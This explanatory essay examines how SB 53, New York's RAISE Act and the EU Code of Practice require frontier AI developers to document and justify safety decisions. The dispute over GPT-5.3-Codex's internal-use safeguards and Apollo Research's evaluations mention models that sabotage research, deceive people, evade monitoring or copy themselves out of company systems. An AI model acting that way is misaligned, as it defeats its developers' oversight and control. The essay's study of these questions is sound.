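# Legal duties to document and justify discretionary AI safety decisions

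## What these laws require companies to write down, and why

Some AI laws leave the hardest safety decisions to the companies that build the models, and require them to document how they decide. Three instruments take this approach to the most capable general-purpose models: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53); New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act); and the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (the Code). Under each, a company writes its own rules for assessing and reducing severe risks, called a framework, and must then follow them. The instruments differ in how much the company must explain the choices it makes under those rules.

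Discretionary safety decisions are choices about risk that the law leaves to the company because no rule could settle them in advance. The clearest example is whether to release a new model. Suppose a company has trained a model that helps biologists plan laboratory work. In tests, the model also gives untrained people some help with steps towards a dangerous pathogen, though experts disagree about how much. Filters in the finished product would block most such requests. Outside testers needed three days to get around the filters, and although the company has closed that gap, nobody knows how long the next one would take to find. The model would also speed up a good deal of legitimate research. The company can release it to everyone, release it only to laboratories it has vetted, or wait.

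A legislature could set the rule in statute, for instance by forbidding the release of any model that scores above a certain level on a named test. That level would have to suit models that nobody has built yet, and developers keep changing both the tests and the safeguards. Alternatively, the state could require a licence before release, as it does for medicines. An agency would then make the judgment on the same uncertain evidence, probably with fewer people who know the model well. A third option is to leave the decision to the company and make it pay damages if people die. This gives the company a reason to be careful, but the penalty comes after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company owns.

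The remaining option is to leave the decision with the company and require a record that others can review. Scholars of regulation call this management-based regulation. The law makes firms plan and document their own risk controls instead of prescribing the controls. The argument for this approach is that the developer ran the tests, knows where they are weak, and can change its safeguards in days. California's legislature made a version of this argument in the findings that open SB 53. The findings, as archived in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), describe a transparent "evidence environment" in which policymakers can protect consumers and "leverage industry expertise". The weakness of this approach is that the company writing the record, which knows the most about the model, also gains the most from releasing it.

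### Who must comply, and from when

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define the companies they cover in almost the same words. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks) using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can pass the threshold by further training a model that started below it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The RAISE Act does not cover companies that only use other firms' models or build products on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). SB 53's definition also excludes them.

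Most of the documentation duties fall on large frontier developers. They alone must publish a framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Both acts define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still produce a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. This report can be brief, covering the release date, languages, intended uses, any restrictions and a few similar facts.

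Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The act has applied since January 1, 2026. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, and on March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

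Both acts are binding statutes, though their future depends partly on the federal government. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley reported that the White House was urging Congress in the spring of 2026 to preempt state AI laws, and advised companies to keep complying unless Congress or the courts intervened.

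Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Systemic risk is the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and applies no revenue test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the Act.

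A company that signs the Code can cite its adherence as evidence that it meets Article 55. A company that does not sign has the same duty, and must satisfy the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, that its own methods are adequate. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published by the independent website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, confirms that providers may take this second route. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* says that signing should mean less paperwork with the regulator. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

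The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied to new releases since August 2, 2025. Until August 2, 2026, the Commission could not enforce them by demanding information, seeking access to models or ordering recalls. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### What the earlier bills would have forbidden

Legislators in California and New York first passed bills that went further. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), cleared the legislature that August and covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Its central provision prohibited a developer from releasing such a model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.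 Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

The bill would also have required developers to have a full shutdown capability in place before training began, take reasonable care over safeguards and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Some of its documentation duties were stricter than anything SB 53 now contains. A developer would have had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a yearly statement to the Attorney General assessing the risk that the company's own safety protocol was inadequate.

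Those documents would instead have been evidence of whether the developer had behaved reasonably. The bill listed considerations for the court in judging this: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models. A company could therefore have followed its own protocol and still broken the law because the protocol was poor.

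Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". In the same message, he endorsed mandatory safety protocols and did not argue against the ban on unreasonable risk itself. He asked instead for a law based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

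That request led to an expert working group, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts, which published its findings in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach, meant to leave room for innovation while reducing material risks. Its recommendations included transparency, reporting of adverse events and thresholds that lawmakers can adapt, according to the National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025). For a release decision, "trust but verify" means roughly that the company may decide, but others should also be able to see the basis for its decision.

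SB 53 is much closer to that idea than to SB 1047. The legislature praised the working group's principles in its findings and declared a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". It left out SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk, shutdown capability, annual audit and penalties that rose with the cost of training. It acknowledged in one finding that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but no operative section imposes a duty of care. The legislature kept the size threshold that Newsom had criticised, but replaced the cost test with a revenue test. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

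New York did much the same, except that its governor signed the stronger text before replacing it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), in its June 2025 version, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban would also have covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The bill required appropriate safeguards and records detailed enough to replicate the developer's tests, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

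The 2026 amendment repealed all of this and substituted text close to California's. The law firm Cooley correctly lists the deployment ban among the provisions removed, but also lists an annual outside audit and whistleblower protections. Neither was in the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, which the amendment identifies as the law it replaces.

Signatories to the Code commit to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, and Article 55 separately obliges them to mitigate those risks. They set their own tests of what is acceptable, but the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) limits that freedom. Under it, signatories recognise that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

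### Four duties that a document can discharge

With the bans gone, much depends on exactly what a company must put in writing. For the biology model, a duty to describe a process would require the company to publish how it reviews test results before a release, while a duty to follow the process would require it to hold that review. A duty to summarise results would require it to disclose what the pathogen tests found and how much outsiders took part in them. A duty to justify a choice, or reasons duty, would require it to state why it judged the remaining risk low enough to release the model.

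Only the duty to give reasons covers the judgment itself. Someone could know the company's procedure, know that staff had followed it, and have read the test results, yet still not know whether the testers' three days reassured management or what management expected to happen when somebody found the next gap.

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a process | Yes, in a public framework | Yes, "in detail", in a public framework | Yes, in a framework sent to the AI Office |
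| Follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise results | Yes, in transparency reports and in summaries on internal use | Yes, in transparency reports and in summaries on internal use | Yes, and at greater length, in the Model Report sent to the AI Office |
| Justify a choice | Only for framework changes and redactions | Only for framework changes and redactions | Yes, at many points, including the decision to proceed with a model |

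SB 53 uses the word "justification" for only two acts. A large frontier developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer that redacts part of a published document must describe the character and justification of the redaction, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats both provisions. Both states also require an incident report to include the reasons an event counts as a critical safety incident, but those reasons explain how the company classified a past event.

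Both statutes require a company to explain publicly why it changed its rules for releasing models, but neither requires it to explain why, given the evidence, it released a model under those rules. Both legislatures were clearly aware of the release decision, since they require a company's framework to cover how it reviews risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy". A summary of the assessment results may still reveal some of the company's reasoning, because an assessment often ends in a conclusion.

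The gap could narrow without a new statute. New York's act allows DIGIT, the office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will implement it, to consider adding reporting or publication requirements by rule. Cooley notes that this power has no counterpart in California. A developer could also promise in its framework to write a rationale for every release, and that promise would be enforceable in both states because developers must comply with their frameworks.

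Under the Code, companies must give reasons much earlier and more often. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act guide, signatories must justify the points in a model's life at which they will run lighter evaluations, the criteria by which they accept risk, and their forecasts of when their models will pass the highest risk tier reached so far. They must also give a rationale for each update to the framework. After release, a signatory must repeat its full assessment if the conditions behind its justification for accepting a model's risk are likely to stop holding. If the company in the example had relied on its filters withstanding days of skilled attack, and someone then published a method that broke them in minutes, it would have to assess the risk again.

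## Frameworks that companies write themselves and must then follow

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover and leaves most of the content to the developer. A company therefore chooses many of its own obligations, but it can break the law by ignoring them.

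### What a framework has to cover

A framework's sections on thresholds, mitigations and review matter most for a release decision. A threshold is the level of capability at which the company starts to treat a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk. For the biology model described earlier, it might be the point at which untrained people can use the model to plan a step towards a pathogen that they could not plan with a search engine. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it defines thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them. The act allows several tiers of threshold but does not set their levels or require developers to use a number or a named test.

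The developer must also describe how it applies mitigations "based on the results" of those assessments, which requires it to connect its tests to its safeguards. A framework that listed tests and filters separately, without explaining which results lead to which filters, would arguably fall short. The act does not specify how strong the mitigations must be at any tier.

The developer must explain how it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company adopted voluntarily before SB 53 passed, illustrates how a company might answer. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A company could describe its review in this much detail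 without stating what evidence would make it hold a model back.

The other seven subjects are:

- how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice;
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- how it secures unreleased model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned;
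- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- what internal governance ensures that staff carry out these processes;
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

A safety framework's wording can leave a company to judge whether it must test a model again. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. This leaves Google to decide what counts as "meaningful" or "material". In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations,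 Google replied that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had carried out further safety evaluations.

### Where New York and the EU ask for more

New York's list has the same ten subjects as SB 53's, in the same order and nearly the same words. The main difference is in the introductory sentence. SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each subject. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the final RAISE Act, requires one that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them. A company can describe its approach by stating principles, but a description of how it handles a subject should cover what its staff do. New York therefore appears to require more, although the act does not define "in detail".

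The Code goes further because it requires a signatory to give reasons, notably for its criteria for accepting risk and its forecasts of when its models will reach higher risk tiers. Neither state's list mentions a forecast or a test for when risk is acceptable. Under Measure 1.1, which sets out the contents of a framework, a signatory must also describe the mitigations it would need at each tier. A framework template from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the Code and has separate sections on accepting risk, timelines to higher tiers and how well mitigations work.

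The state laws require companies to publish more, however, since a signatory of the Code may publish only a summary of the framework it sends to the AI Office. For example, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both SB 53 and the Code, and describes it as its full framework for California and a public summary of the one it keeps for the EU. OpenAI does not forecast in the published document when its models will reach higher tiers.

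### How a promise becomes enforceable

Before these laws, a company that broke its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make compliance with the framework a statutory duty. New York's attorney general may sue a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and California's has the same power. In California the penalty can reach $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it listed among the bill's main effects that companies would answer publicly for the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties.

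To win such a case, the attorney general would have to show what the framework required and that the company did not comply. The attorney general would not need to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed. The company's wording matters a great deal because a court would treat the framework much like a regulation, even though the company wrote it.

Both acts also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and compliance with the framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, but there is no such exception to the duty to comply. A company that sincerely misread its own framework could therefore have a defence against the charge of misleading the public and still be liable for not following the framework.

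### The incentive to promise little

Suppose the company with the biology model is drafting its framework and has two versions of a clause in front of it. One reads:

> Before we release a model that helps untrained people complete more than 20% of the steps in our pathogen-planning test, two outside teams will each spend at least 100 hours trying to defeat its filters. We will not release the model if either team finds a method that works on more than 5% of our dangerous questions.

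The alternative reads:

> We will apply safeguards proportionate to each model's risks and release the model once we are satisfied that the safeguards reduce those risks to an appropriate level.

An investigator could check compliance with the 100-hour clause using test scores, contracts and time sheets. But if a team defeats the filters and the company closes the gap, the clause doesn't specify whether the company can release the model at once or the teams must start again. Under the "proportionate" clause, an investigator could check almost nothing except whether somebody at the company was satisfied.

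Suppose two companies each arrange 90 hours of outside testing per team, but only one has adopted the 100-hour clause. That company has broken the law, while the other probably has not, even though it did the same work. A lawyer trying to reduce a company's legal risk will prefer the "proportionate" clause, and will also prefer a promise of 50 hours to one of 100. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, calling SB 53's minimum low. Johnston described that minimum as adopting a safety plan of one's choice, communicating honestly about it and not violating it.

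A precise clause can help outsiders criticize a company even when the company says the clause does not apply. According to Gallagher, xAI wrote in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Outsiders could make the criticism only because xAI had named a test and a number. The account comes from a critic, and the events happened before SB 53 took effect.

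Precise thresholds also shift commercial pressure onto the measurements. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, said that its earlier version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced a costly slowdown. He added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. The 100-hour clause could create the same pressure, because a company that wanted to avoid the outside testing would have a reason to find that its model completed 19% of the steps.

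Loose wording also has better justifications. A pathogen test loses its value if the questions leak into training data, and a company that has tied its safeguards to that test may end up relying on a score it no longer trusts. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who says SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Excessive precision is still less harmful than it first appears, because a company can revise an outdated clause. It must then publish and justify the change.

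### What could keep frameworks specific

Publication lets outsiders compare companies' promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies and notes where the Code and SB 53 give relevant guidance. A company with no threshold for cyberattacks would stand out, and customers, employees or journalists might ask why. But comparison can also weaken promises, because a company's lawyers can look for the loosest clause that a competitor has published without trouble and copy it. SB 53 also does not penalize a company for having the weakest framework in the industry, whereas under SB 1047 a court would have compared a developer's protocol with those of its peers.

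The ten subjects set a minimum for what a framework must contain. A framework that left out mitigations would not comply, even if the company followed the rest of it faithfully. It is less clear whether a vague clause counts as a description. A prosecutor could argue that the "proportionate" clause doesn't describe how the company applies mitigations because it merely repeats the statutory heading. That argument is stronger in New York, where the description must be detailed. If a court accepted it, vague wording would no longer be the safe choice, because the company could be liable for the clause itself.

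Gallagher argues that legislators should stop letting companies draft their own standards. She points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. She thinks auditing alone would not help, because an auditor who checks a company against a framework that requires little will probably find that it complied. An independent standard-setter would remove the incentive to write weak clauses, but it would need to know enough about models and safeguards to write good ones. Legislators left the drafting to developers because of this difficulty.

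Regulators could instead explain how much detail they expect. New York's DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to define "in detail" for each subject. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that DIGIT's parent department has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. SB 53 gives California's OES a narrower power, to accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's, so any OES guidance on how detailed frameworks should be would probably be only advisory.

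*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and on government bodies to verify the companies' claims. This arrangement favours clauses like the 100-hour one, because an official cannot verify that safeguards were "proportionate" without first deciding what the word means. The report may have some influence in Sacramento because Michael Chen, one of its writers, has since joined OES.

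### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI already had detailed safety policies when SB 53 passed. Both companies wrote new documents to comply with it and kept the older policies as voluntary ones.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sorts model capabilities into tiers. Anthropic said it would use the framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs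 from the law.

In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would ensure companies could not quietly abandon their commitments later. The third major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, openly dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. According to the company's account of the two documents, this change did not trigger the statutory duty to justify a modification, because the policy was not its designated framework under SB 53.

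Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner than the voluntary policy and objects that its risk tiers carry no binding mitigations. She concludes that Anthropic has kept its detailed commitments where no law can enforce them. Anthropic's announcement mentions an "approach to mitigations" but lists none that a given tier would require.

OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical threats, the upper two capability tiers in the new document closely match the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, though the consequences of reaching them differ. Tier 2 for cyberattacks, for instance, repeats most of the older definition of "High", under which a model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations,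 for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. For loss of control, the new document bases its tiers on a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive people and evade monitoring. The Preparedness Framework has no such tiers, and its nearest thresholds concern AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
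|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary policy | OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 |
| Scale of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Cyber capability at "High" or Tier 2 | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | "Appropriate" mitigations, tailored to the model's capability and deployment |
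| Cyber capability at "Critical" or Tier 3 | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls | No separate rule; OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |

The legally binding document covers smaller catastrophes and more kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, which the Code addresses but SB 53 does not. Its wording on safeguards is closer to the "proportionate" clause. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

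Some promises in OpenAI's framework are nonetheless easy to check. OpenAI commits to assessing the framework at least every 12 months and to publishing material changes, with justifications, within 30 days. It also promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. SB 53 doesn't require this documentation, as the Code does, but OpenAI made the promise in its California framework without limiting it to Europe, so California's attorney general could probably enforce it. A company that writes one document for several laws may therefore be bound by the stricter law's duties in the more lenient jurisdiction too.

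A company may have legitimate reasons to keep two documents. OpenAI says its older policy defines catastrophe differently and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. Companies may also be more willing to publish ambitious or experimental commitments if they don't risk a penalty for every sentence. But a reader who wants to know what the company must do has to ignore the more detailed document.

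The legal separation may also be less clear than the companies suggest. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so an older policy could qualify whatever the company calls it. OpenAI writes that its two documents together describe its practices. A company would reply that the act requires it to follow one framework and that it has said which one. Even if a court agreed, the ban on misleading statements would still apply to what the company said about its voluntary policy, because it covers any material statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

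### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required. The Frontier Governance Framework did not yet exist, and the allegation rests on the assumption that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 at the time. Nolan reported that OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

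OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5. The company wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was its first launch to be treated as "High" for cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber evaluations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was capable enough to count as High, but could not rule it out, so it applied the associated safeguards as a precaution.

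The Preparedness Framework lists the risk and safeguards for each capability level in a table. For High cyber capability, the safeguards include "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. The disputed requirement therefore concerned OpenAI's own use of the model. Safeguards against misuse by customers were a separate item, which the system card describes at length.

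OpenAI's answer relies on the neighbouring column, where the policy describes how a model could escape the company's controls if it had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models with both capabilities, and would make this clearer in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

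The wording favours the critics of this reading, because the condition appears in the description of the risk and not in the requirement. The reading does have some logic, since the safeguards exist to address that risk. But a separate table in the policy already requires OpenAI to report on its safeguards against misalignment if a model has both long-range autonomy and High capability in any tracked category. If the cyber requirement also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that rule. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Well before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that the policy "probably" required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment at High cyber capability.

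OpenAI's reading also depends on a finding about long-range autonomy, which it had limited means to test. The company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for this and relied on proxies. Other results in the system card were mixed. OpenAI's cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model was better at sabotage than its predecessors, but in short tasks where testers had told it to commit sabotage. It also found low rates of covert deception. OpenAI applied safeguards for cyber capability because it could not rule out the danger, but for autonomy it treated a lack of evidence as sufficient reason not to require them.

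The system card also suggests that the difference in interpretation mattered in practice. OpenAI was monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that such monitoring does not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report for internal deployment would require. If the critics' reading is right, OpenAI would have needed more than this monitoring before using the model internally on a large scale.

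California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation. Any case would have required a court to decide what OpenAI's table meant, and SB 53 contains no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. In contract disputes, courts often interpret ambiguous text against the party that drafted it. Applying that principle to frameworks would make unclear drafting riskier for companies. A court might instead hesitate to penalize a company for breaching a rule that reasonable people read differently, which would reward unclear drafting.

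The framework that OpenAI adopted in May 2026 makes a repeat of this argument less likely because it has no equivalent of the disputed sentence. It does not require misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment at Tier 2 or make them depend on autonomy. If the same facts arose under this framework, the attorney general would have to argue that OpenAI's mitigations were not "appropriate".

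## Giving reasons for releasing a model

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about which safeguards OpenAI had promised, not its reasons for releasing the model. Neither state law requires a company to explain why it considers a model safe enough to release, but the Code does. A signatory must say in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, apply that test with an allowance for error, and send the AI Office its reasons for going ahead.

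### Setting the limit before the test

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) starts from acceptance criteria, the tests a company sets for itself to decide whether a risk is low enough to proceed. Under Measure 4.1, a company that signs the code normally defines these criteria as tiers of capability for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company may also consider the model's tendencies, such as how readily it deceives people, or an estimate of the risk itself.

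The company must then explain how its criteria keep the risk acceptable. If it treats a model as dangerous at 70% on a particular test, it might justify that limit by showing that volunteers who had help from models scoring below 70% planned laboratory work no better than volunteers with a search engine. It must also show that the overall risk is acceptable, which matters when a model is just below the limit for several risks at once. The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could set different limits and both comply, provided that each gives adequate reasons.

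These reasons belong in the framework, which the company must approve at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The company must give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of approving it. The AI Office should therefore usually know the limit before it learns whether a new model exceeds it.

When the company applies its criteria, it must add a safety margin that allows for the model improving after the assessment, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that fail. The assessment may be wrong because testers didn't draw out everything the model can do (under-elicitation), and similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past. Safeguards may fail because attackers get around a filter or switch it off. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but gives no size or formula.

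Under Measure 4.2, a company must act if it does not find the risks acceptable, or can foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable. Before it goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment from the beginning.

### How a safety margin decides a case

Suppose the company with the biology model has set a tier that starts at a score of 70% on a test of troubleshooting dangerous laboratory work. For models in that tier, its framework requires the company to use filters that can withstand skilled attack and to give access only to vetted laboratories. The model scores 62%. A company that looked only at the score would release the model to everyone without those safeguards.

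The company knows, however, that its testers rarely get the best out of a new model. When they returned to its last three models with better prompts and tools, the scores rose by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points. Further training and new tools after release added another 1, 3 and 5 points within six months. The company therefore calculates:

adjusted score = measured score + allowance for under-elicitation + allowance for later improvement

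If the company uses the average of the past gains, the allowances are 4 and 3 points and the adjusted score is 69%, just below the tier. If it uses the largest past gains, the allowances are 6 and 5 points and the same model and test results give an adjusted score of 73%, so the company must treat the tier as reached.

An analyst who wanted to release the model might object that the two worst cases are unlikely to occur together. He could combine them the way engineers often combine independent errors, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives √(6² + 5²) ≈ 7.8 points. The adjusted score would then be 69.8%, and the model would pass again. But this formula suits errors that can fall on either side of the true value and partly cancel out, whereas the corrections for under-elicitation and later improvement both raise the score. A sounder method would add the two averages,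 for 7 points, and apply the formula only to the 2-point gap between each average and its worst case, for another √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points. The margin is then 9.8 points and the adjusted score 71.8%.

| How the company sets the margin | Margin (points) | Adjusted score | 70% tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 62% | Not reached |
| Average past gains | 7 | 69% | Not reached |
| Largest past gains, combined as independent errors | 7.8 | 69.8% | Not reached |
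| Average past gains plus their combined spread | 9.8 | 71.8% | Reached |
| Largest past gains, added together | 11 | 73% | Reached |

The larger margins are easier to defend. Three models make a small sample, and if the gains grew from one model to the next, even the largest margin may be too small. Too narrow a margin would also do much more harm, because anyone could get dangerous help from the model, whereas too wide a margin would only add unnecessary filters and vetting. The company could fairly reply that a margin wide enough for every surprise would push most capable models over the limit and hinder legitimate researchers. The Code leaves this choice to the company but requires it to disclose the details of the margin, so the AI Office should be able to see which calculation the company relied on.

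The company may still be able to release a model that reaches the tier. It can apply the safeguards that its framework requires at that tier and then assess the remaining risk. Its margin must then also allow for the safeguards failing. Outside testers needed only three days to get around the filters, so the company should expect someone to do it again. It might assume that a new method will appear every month, and rely on monitoring to detect dangerous use so that it can close each gap within a day.

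A company can also reduce its margin by testing more. If a skilled outside team tested the model for another two weeks, the company could replace part of its allowance for under-elicitation with a measurement. If the team raised the score to 65% and then ran out of ideas, the company could defend a smaller allowance for whatever the team had missed. A company that tested the released model every month would need to allow for only a month of improvement between tests.

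### What the Model Report has to explain

Once a signatory has decided to go ahead, it records its reasons in the Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margin;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- a description of how the company made the decision, including whether outside evaluators or other outsiders informed it.

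The framework explains why 70% is a sensible limit, while the Model Report explains why this model, with its safeguards, is acceptable under that limit.

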